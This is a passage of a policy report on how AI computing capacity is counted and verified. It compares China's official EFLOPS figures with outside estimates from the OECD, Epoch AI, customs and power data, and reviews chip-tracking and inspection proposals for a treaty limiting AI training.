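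Intelligent computing is one of China's three official categories of computing. *智能算力服务研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) distinguishes it from general computing and supercomputing, and describes AI computing services as using graphics processors and NPUs, which are chips designed specifically for AI. The category is therefore much closer to AI compute than Europe's figures for installed power. But the announcements give no breakdown by chip, so the total does not distinguish old graphics cards from new accelerators.

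Xinhua (2026) gives the June total as 2,185 EFLOPS in 16-bit numbers (FP16). Older Chinese figures can include computing other than AI. A white paper translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives 135 EFLOPS for 2020, of which AI made up only a little over 40 per cent.

The National Data Administration presents its own series, which the table compares with the ministry's in EFLOPS. The ministry's 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates it announced a year later.

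| Date | Industry ministry | Data administration and related bodies |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | about 789 | |
| End of September 2025 | about 1,054 | |
| End of 2025 | | 1,590 |
| End of March 2026 | | 1,880 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2,400 |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | |

Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, gave the June figure of 2,400 EFLOPS, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). He put growth since the end of 2025 at 50.9 per cent, which fits the data administration's earlier total exactly. His June figure is 215 EFLOPS higher than the ministry's, or about 217,000 H100s. Joining the ministry's series to the data administration's would also show China's capacity rising by half in the last three months of 2025. Capacity may really have grown that fast, but it is at least as likely that the two bodies count different sets of machines.

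A forum could ask China to explain the gap, as steel officials asked members about their returns. It would need to ask soon to have a stable baseline for judging China's plans. The ministry aims for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, with single clusters of 100,000 chips or more, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*.

### Two monitoring platforms

Chinese officials have openly acknowledged problems with their information. Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) lists scattered facilities, unclear baseline figures and slow monitoring among the problems that led the industry ministry to build an automated system. The ministry's China Computing Platform now connects platforms in all 31 mainland provinces and also sells more than 2,000 computing products as a marketplace.

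The data administration runs another platform to monitor machines and eventually direct work to them. At the end of 2025 it monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule work on only 110 EFLOPS, about 7 per cent of the national total, according to figures published by CCPIT, China's trade promotion body. CGTN (2026) reported that the platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS by the end of March, about 72 per cent of the total. By late August it was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is at most two-thirds of either official total for June, because national capacity had grown much faster than the platform's coverage.

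Official announcements call it a "trial and verification platform", but verification here means testing the technology, and nobody checks declarations as in arms control. The data come from operators. When Shanghai's data bureau (2026) invited companies to supply its city platform, it required them to report the type and scale of their computing resources and offered them access to local customers in return. This suits a company with spare capacity to rent out. A large internet company that needs all its chips for its own models gains little, so the machines outside the platform may include some of the most important ones.

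The platforms could also help with the uneven use of computing centres, which capacity totals hide. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, found large differences in how heavily AI computing centres were used, particularly among those led by local governments or state-backed companies. A local government that wants to announce a computing centre can build one that has no customers, much as provinces once protected steel mills.

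### Why the two countries' numbers cannot be added

The ratio between a chip's peak speeds in different number formats varies by design. Dongarra (2026) gives ratings for the LX2, a Chinese processor for scientific and AI work, and the table compares them with Nvidia's ratings for the H100.

| Number format | One LX2, trillion FLOP/s | One H100, trillion FLOP/s | H100s matching 100,000 LX2s |
|---|---|---|---|
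| 64-bit | 60.3 | 34 | about 177,000 |
| 32-bit | 120.6 | 67 | about 180,000 |
| 16-bit | 241.2 | 990 | about 24,000 |

The LX2 doubles its speed each time the numbers it processes are halved in length. The H100 also doubles its speed from 64-bit to 32-bit, but it is almost 15 times faster at 16-bit than at 32-bit because it has special circuits for multiplying large tables of short numbers, which is most of the work in training a model. A country with 100,000 LX2s could honestly declare more capacity than a country with 100,000 H100s in one format and a quarter as much in another. The forum can't convert a national total from one format to another unless it knows which chips the total includes.

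The same difficulty affects China's latest total of 2,592 EFLOPS. That figure is for 16-bit speed and equals about 2.6 million H100s. A reader who assumed 8-bit speed would get 1.3 million. One who assumed 32-bit speed, which was common in AI training until a few years ago, would get about 39 million, well over twice the world's stock at the start of 2026.

Mixing number formats also distorts national shares. China's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 is for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's estimate of the world stock in January 2026, 15 million H100-equivalents, comes to about 14,800 EFLOPS in that format, which gives China a share of nearly 11 per cent. The estimate itself uses 8-bit speed, which makes the world stock about 29,700 EFLOPS, and dividing China's figure by that total gives a share of 5 per cent.

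Even the corrected share is below the 15 per cent that the UN panel reported. The difference may arise partly because the panel's data are older, and partly because Epoch AI counts chips on delivery while China's total presumably covers installed machines. Official returns could also miss some owners, especially those with smuggled chips. Without an American return, the comparison depends on an outside estimate for every country except China. If the United States reported only what its new surveys are likely to produce, the forum would have electricity use in terawatt-hours from the United States and computing capacity in EFLOPS from China.

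### Reasons to disclose and reasons to withhold

US policymakers have given two reasons for collecting data, and they point to different forms of disclosure. The Commerce Department wanted its cluster reports to "bolster our national defense", according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. That purpose suggests confidential files for officials. Warren argued in 2026 that "Americans deserve to know" how much energy data centres use and how that affects their bills, which calls for public figures, but only on electricity.

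The military value that justified the cluster reports is also a reason not to share them abroad. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes American AI strategy as based on the assumption that the country can stay ahead of China by amassing advanced chips and controlling their export. An administration that believes this has little reason to give China an accurate list of American clusters. Operators would probably object on grounds of commercial secrecy, as they did in Europe.

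American officials have become more willing to spread American computing abroad. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in 2025 that the country had "a duty to promote American technological leadership" and should not merely protect its lead. An agreement with the United Arab Emirates that year envisaged the Emirates importing 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips annually. Export licensing can therefore give the US government chip counts for some foreign countries, but the government has no equivalent official count for its own territory.

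Publishing a large and growing total lets China advertise its progress and helps its planners decide where to build. Xinhua reported that President Xi Jinping called for a fairer system of global AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and offered other countries 5,000 training places. Having made that case, China could find it awkward to refuse to discuss its own capacity. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) argues that American and Chinese positions have moved apart, and a forum would have to recruit both governments despite that divide.

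China leaves out the details that export controls make sensitive. Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said of his company's difficulties that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in Egan). A breakdown by chip would show Washington how well the bans were working, how many restricted chips had arrived anyway, and how quickly Chinese-made chips were replacing them. American officials could use this information to tighten the controls. China's experience in the steel forum is another reason for caution, because other governments could present half-empty computing centres as evidence of subsidised excess capacity.

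A single 16-bit total reveals much less, which is probably why China is willing to publish it. The United States could publish an equivalent at fairly little risk to security, since its companies already announce many of their largest clusters to investors, and outsiders estimate the rest. The difficulty is mostly administrative, because no American agency now collects the number, and the rule that would have supplied part of it lapsed along with the order it was based on.

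## Counting compute from outside: the OECD cloud survey, Epoch AI and electricity data

Until governments count their AI chips on a common basis, comparable figures have to come from outside estimates. Researchers look up what cloud companies offer for rent, study satellite images and company accounts, or work from electricity use. None of these methods requires governments to report data, just as the OECD could keep estimating Chinese steel capacity after China left the steel forum. A compute forum would have less to do as these methods improve.

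### What cloud companies offer for rent

Cloud companies publish lists of the chips that customers can rent at each location. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses these lists to survey countries. The paper came from a collaboration between the OECD and Oxford University Innovation, the university's commercial arm. For each country, the researchers count the cloud regions (the geographic areas in which a provider groups its data centres) and record which AI chips each region offers.

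The method covers nine providers, up from six in a 2023 pilot. Together, the nine receive over 70 per cent of the world's spending on public cloud services. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, 101 of them in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD members hosted chips powerful enough to train advanced models, and four more hosted chips suitable only for running them. The other 21 members had no AI chips on their territory that the public could rent.

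The OECD has since automated the survey and made it more detailed. Software now queries the public interfaces of seven providers, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, and records the chips on offer in each availability zone. An availability zone is a subdivision of a region and may contain one or more data centres. Staff sort the chips into four tiers by capability, and each zone gets the tier of its most capable chip.

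The survey shows which chips a zone offers but not how many, because providers do not disclose quantities. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip about a third as fast as an H100, is in the top tier alongside the much newer B200. A zone with eight A100s therefore gets the same rating as a zone with 100,000 B200s, though the second has tens of thousands of times as much computing power.

The survey also leaves out government-funded machines and the clusters that companies build for themselves. Of the five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, three belong to SpaceXAI, Oracle and Meta, none of which is among the seven providers it covers. Oracle is due to be added later. A ministry can use the survey to check whether a local start-up could rent a training chip nearby, but not to rank countries by capacity. A country could triple its stock of chips in a year without any change in its score.

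### Measuring a data centre by its cooling

Epoch AI works from individual sites, which its staff find through company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media, and sometimes while studying a nearby site. In satellite images they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database. They use building permits and company statements for information the images do not show, such as planned expansion.

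Cooling equipment is the best outward sign of capacity, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Staff identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. They then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

site power = IT power × peak PUE

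The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE is Epoch AI's usual overhead factor of 1.2 or 1.4.

Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and used the model to estimate their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which gives 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion of about 4.4 kW of heat removed for every 3 gallons a minute.

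The model is not always so accurate. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, although Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch expects an estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes much larger errors. When staff applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

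Comparing several sources for the same site reduces the risk of relying on any one of them. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of power per building, based on permits, cooling, chip numbers and other evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI staff settled on 147 MW.

Estimating compute from power is less certain, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. If the operator has not announced them, Epoch AI assumes that a new building contains the chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier. The table shows Epoch AI's latest figures for the five largest sites. It also shows figures for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the same way in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The last column divides power by compute.

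| Site | Owner | IT power, MW | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
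| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | up to 286 | about 100,000 | up to about 2.8 |

Colossus 2 now has more power than New Carlisle, which had the most in November. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because its Amazon-designed chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's latest.

Epoch AI's list has grown to 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates the list covers 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. If the missing sites used the same power per unit of compute, the world total would be about 34 GW of IT power, with an interval of 20 to 52 GW. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of missing capacity.

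China is harder to cover. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and information on Chinese computing is scarce. Few other organisations publish this kind of work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite but sells its results. It adds that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

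### Counting chips from company accounts

Epoch AI makes a separate estimate of the world total from chip sales. Analysts divide the AI chip revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter among its products, then divide each product's revenue by its average price to estimate how many were sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales compares the results with figures that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave in late 2025. Huang said that, outside China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The underestimate for the newer chips, about 15 per cent, matters more because each one does more computing.

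Evidence for other companies is thinner. For Google's chips, analysts start from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimate a production cost. For Huawei, they rely on other analysts' figures. They are least confident about Amazon. Most of the resulting intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

Epoch AI's January 2026 figure was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It later put cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million, of which about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install. A forum that used such figures as a baseline would have to record which version it used, as steel officials learned when the OECD revised its series.

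### What electricity data add

The IEA's figures of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 and 950 for 2030 cover data centres of every kind. Its scenarios for 2035, published in 2025, range from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, depending largely on how fast companies adopt AI and how quickly grids can connect new sites.

Few governments measure data centres' total electricity use, so analysts usually estimate it by multiplying the number of servers in use by assumed power draws and running hours. These estimates can't independently confirm a chip count, because both depend on sales data. Measured consumption could provide an independent check, but the closest available data, from Europe's compulsory reports, added up to about a fifth of the IEA's estimate for the EU.

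Even an accurate electricity total would be of little use for estimating AI capacity. A 5 per cent error in the figure of 485 terawatt-hours would be 24 terawatt-hours, or an average draw of 2.8 GW. If AI sites run at 70 per cent of capacity on average and need 30 per cent extra power for cooling and other overheads, that is about 3 GW of computing equipment, enough for 2.2 million H100s or for GB200s equivalent to 3.7 million H100s. China's whole declared capacity in September 2026 was about 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

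Electricity data are much more useful for a single site. A utility's record of a new 300 MW connection does not depend on Epoch AI's cooling model, so agreement between the two is good evidence that the site is about that size. That agreement doesn't show what the site computes.

### Why sales do not show where chips are

Sales figures identify the buyer, but the buyer may install the chips in another country, rent them to foreign customers or resell them. In October 2026 Epoch AI added a database that uses customs records to track where chips go. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so chips bound for anywhere else have to cross a border. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which summarises the results, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何,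 2026) puts the American share at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, so a forum that counted chips instead of compute would report nearly double China's share of compute.

Customs records depend on what exporters and importers declare. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Importers in China had less reason to hide the shipments, because selling the restricted chips is legal there. Two countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were servers like those in the largest American smuggling case, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

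American prosecutors brought that case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. The public allegations through 2025 total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Some of the allegations may be false and some smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI built two models. One scales up the known diversions, assuming that investigators have found between 10 and 80 per cent of all diversions. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each.

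The two models give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI compute in China, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Other analysts have reached broadly similar numbers, but these add less support than they seem to because the estimates are not all independent. Epoch AI modelled its grey-market estimate on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, based its own smuggling estimate on the same work.

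At a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). In 2025 Nvidia had publicly doubted that large-scale diversion was happening. Huang's admission therefore removes one objection to counting smuggled chips, but it does not show how many there are.

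*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, from SemiAnalysis' own data, that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure means IT power, it could power about 1 million H100s, or newer chips equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s.

It is unclear whether China's official total, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million from legal imports and Chinese factories, or about 1.9 million with the median estimate for smuggling added. The official total could therefore include some of the smuggled chips, all of them if smuggling was below the median estimate, or none if China produced more chips than Epoch AI assumes.

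Chinese customers can also rent computing capacity from foreign cloud services, which American rules generally permitted as of April 2026, although Washington has since changed its export rules. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, reported that this use will equal about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Adding the 2026 figure to the 2.6 million H100-equivalents that China declared in September gives about 3.6 million available to Chinese users. A forum that asked governments only about machines on their own territory would attribute more than a quarter of that total to other countries.

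### A declaration that does not match the power

Suppose a country declares 500,000 H100-equivalents, and outside analysts put its AI data centres at 1,000 MW. If the declared chips are all H100s, which each draw about 1.4 kW including their share of servers and networks, the computing equipment should need 700 MW. The extra 300 MW could run about 214,000 more H100s.

Different definitions of power could explain almost all of the gap. If the 1,000 MW is site power and the declared 700 MW is IT power, a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 would raise the declared figure to between 840 and 980 MW. Timing could also explain much of the gap. If the country's power capacity doubles every ten months, as the record for the largest single site has, a declaration that is three months old would be about 160 MW too low.

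There are other innocent explanations. The buildings may contain 300 MW of ordinary servers, or an operator may have installed cooling for chips that have not arrived. The analysts may also have overestimated the capacity. If all of it is at one site, Epoch AI's stated error implies that about one estimate in ten would be too high by this much. If it is spread across ten sites, random errors would mostly cancel out, but if the analysts misidentified the same cooling units at ten identical buildings, all ten estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

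Several kinds of omission would produce the same 300 MW. The government may have counted only domestic companies and missed an American cloud provider's site. Operators may have left out smuggled chips to protect their suppliers, or the government may have withheld a military cluster. Power data alone cannot distinguish these omissions from innocent explanations. Overheads of 1.2 and a three-month delay would together raise the expected figure to about 1,030 MW, so a government that wanted to hide 200,000 chips could easily find an excuse. A forum could remove some of these excuses by specifying in advance the date, the type of power and how to count empty halls.

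If the 1,000 MW came from electricity meters, the gap would be larger. On average, AI data centres draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so an average load of 1,000 MW implies a capacity of 1,250 to 1,670 MW.

The type of chip changes the result even more. The table repeats the calculation for four types of equipment, treating the 1,000 MW as site power with a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The figures for 2028 come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which projects that the site will run 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW that year.

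| Equipment | kW per H100-equivalent | IT power for 500,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents that 1,000 MW of site power could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 | 700 MW | 510,000–595,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 0.83 | 415 MW | 860,000–1.0 million |
| Google's expected mix at Omaha, 2028 | 0.44 | 220 MW | 1.6–1.9 million |
| Huawei chips at Horinger | up to 2.8 | up to 1,400 MW | from 255,000–300,000 |

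If the country uses H100s, its declaration is nearly right. If it uses GB200s, it could have 360,000 to 500,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, more than the 320,000 in the earlier example of a 10^27 FLOP training run. If it uses Huawei's chips, it may have declared more than it could power. The same declaration and satellite images can therefore support an accusation of either hiding chips or exaggerating, because neither shows which chips the country uses.

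The range will widen as new chips arrive. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, while many H100s are still in service. Before a forum could use power as a check, it would need each country's capacity broken down by chip type, or at least by generation. Verifying that breakdown would still require evidence from inside the buildings, through inspections or checks on the chips themselves.

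### What governments and companies would have to add

Outside estimates already show that the world's AI compute is growing quickly, that the United States has most of it and that China is a distant second. These findings would hold even if the estimates were off by 50 per cent. Outside estimates also show when the largest American sites open and roughly how big they are, months before an annual questionnaire would. A forum that published only world totals and a ranking of the leading countries would therefore add little.

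The estimates are much less reliable for other countries. An error of 50 per cent would still leave the United States in first place, but it could reverse the order of two countries in the middle of the table. Governments could help most by listing sites under 100 MW and sites in places without public permits, and by separating AI equipment from other servers. They could also show which announced projects have power contracts.

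Companies hold information that most governments lack. Cloud providers know who rents their machines and how heavily they use them, and chip sellers know what they shipped. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how useful sellers' records can be. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes senators' questions to Huang about the company. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Satellite images could not have revealed this shortfall of about 50,000 chips, and the count alone does not show where they went.

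A forum could also reduce the dependence on one research institute, Epoch AI. The UN panel's national shares and the Federal Reserve's charts both use its data, so an error there would spread to both. Members could pay for a second estimate by a team using different assumptions. They could also compare records that outsiders cannot see. For example, only the Malaysian and Chinese customs services can match their declarations shipment by shipment to find which servers account for the missing $3.2 billion.

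## Proposals to verify declared compute under an AI agreement

If governments agreed to limit AI training, an unexplained gap between a country's declared chips and its power data could mean cheating. A member would gain most by hiding the chips that would let it exceed the limit, so the errors would all be undercounts instead of partly cancelling out, as they do in a market report. Inspectors would need only a rough total, but they would have to know about every cluster large enough to matter.

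Its size depends on the cap. As in the earlier worked example, the table is based on H100s averaging 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days. The last column compares the number of H100s with Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Cap on one training run | H100s that reach it in 90 days | Power of computing hardware | Share of world AI compute |
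|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | about 460 MW | 2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | about 46 MW | 0.2% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | about 0.46 MW | 0.002% |

Satellite images would show a 460 MW site. A hall with 320 H100s would fall just below the EU's reporting threshold, and two of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks could do the same work.

### A draft treaty with very low limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty with the lowest of these caps. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, argue that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

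The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of what developers have recently used for their most advanced models. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, data and expected FLOP in advance, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, the ban on further training would start at 10^23 FLOP.

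The proposed limits are this low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They also leave a margin for better algorithms. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors would count FLOP in the number format the chips used or as the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever was higher, so an operator could not lower its total by choosing a different format. Number format is one of the ambiguities in China's and America's existing figures.

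Governments would have 120 days to find and register every "covered chip cluster", meaning any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count as a group if they were in the same place, had fast enough connections between them, or worked together over a network. A single GB200 rack would qualify. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

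The register would list each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and connections, along with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval from the treaty's technical staff. Broken chips would count as working until the staff certified their destruction, which would close a loophole like the one idle furnaces created in China's steel rules.

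Large data centres could stay in place under the same owners, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap annual production so that no member could build up a large stock and then leave.

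Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely but would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. As with the IEA's oil-sharing guarantee, countries would get this benefit only if they accepted the reporting duties.

Under the proposal, governments would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add obligations later, because they are not expected to accept everything at once. Registration could also proceed in steps, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents registered in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. A gradual start would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but it would also give cheats more time to hide chips. The proposal cites the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

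### Layers of evidence

Inspectors could not verify limits this low from declarations alone, so they would combine several kinds of evidence, some of them outside the declaring government's control.

| Layer | What it can establish | Readiness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The sites and chips that a government admits to | Ready wherever a law makes operators report | Locations and chip types, at least to other parties |
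| Production and sales records | How many chips left the factories, and who first bought them | Companies hold the records but do not share them | Customers and order sizes |
| Imagery and power data | Whether a large site exists, and its rough size | In use | Little that outsiders could not already see |
| Inspection | How many chips are in a building and, with continuing access, what they are doing | Counting could start at once; most checks on use need years of research | Building layouts, and possibly customers' data and model designs |
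| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is when it responds | Software exists; a version that could withstand a hostile state does not | Approximate location, and any server data the maker collects |

Production records are the best test of whether a declaration is complete, because undeclared chips also had to be manufactured. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three companies dominate the fast memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore count most new AI chips. They would learn much less about China's growing domestic industry unless China let them in. Production records also show the customers that chipmakers refused to name to the US government in 2021.

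Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Such sites can be hard to find, and developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over several locations. The two proposals share an author, so their agreement on this point is not independent support.

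Imagery and power data work well for big sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 14 MW if the chips were H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100, yet their proposed treaty would require registration of sites well below that size. To find sites with fewer than 100 chips, inspectors would depend on sales records, national police and whistleblowers.

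Inspection is the only verification method that can settle most disputes about a particular building. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites needed no new technology. Inspectors could count chips, record serial numbers and leave cameras to check that nobody moves the chips. A treaty would also need challenge inspections, which one country can request when it suspects another of hiding something.

The draft gives the power to approve challenge inspections to an executive council whose founding members would be the United States and China. The council would generally decide by consensus. If that rule applied to challenge inspections, either country could block an inspection of its own sites, much as China blocked the extension of the steel forum. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

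### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a complete count of chips does not show whether a developer has broken a training limit, because it does not show how the chips were used. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips did and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

A site with 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the largest permitted run would take about 0.7 million chip-hours at the efficiency assumed in the table, about 3 per cent of the total, so the operator would have to account for the other 97 per cent. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the largest permitted run would take nearly 700 million chip-hours, 32 times what the site can provide, so inspectors could ignore the site unless its operator might be linking it with others. Raising the cap is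 therefore a simple way to make verification less intrusive, although it would also allow much more capable models.

To test an operator's records, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the models and data, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to arrange. Limiting the connections between chips would intrude less, because inspectors would have to see the cables but not the code. In Scher and Thiergart's example, groups of 128 chips have fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything else. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but they could not efficiently exchange the results needed to train a large model together. The method would need only minor changes to existing technology.

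Another option, FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of the mechanisms they review need years of research before anyone could use them, and they regard physical access as the substitute until then.

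Running AI models is harder to police than training them. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Developers now use models for a much larger share of their research, so a treaty signed today might have to monitor what models are used for as well as how much compute went into training them.

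### Chip location checks and the US bill

The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, has a narrower purpose and would be much less intrusive. It would require companies to track the advanced AI chips they export so that officials could catch smuggling to China, but it would not limit training or put foreign inspectors in American data centres.

One way to locate a chip is to time its response to a message. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within one millisecond of sending the message, the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

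Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the research centre CSET reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in China, but not always from one in Malaysia, just across the strait. The chip also proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for instance by having another computer answer from the approved site.

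On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates chips' locations from server data and signal delays, and already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Even if these were all GB200s, 100,000 would be only about 1 per cent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement.

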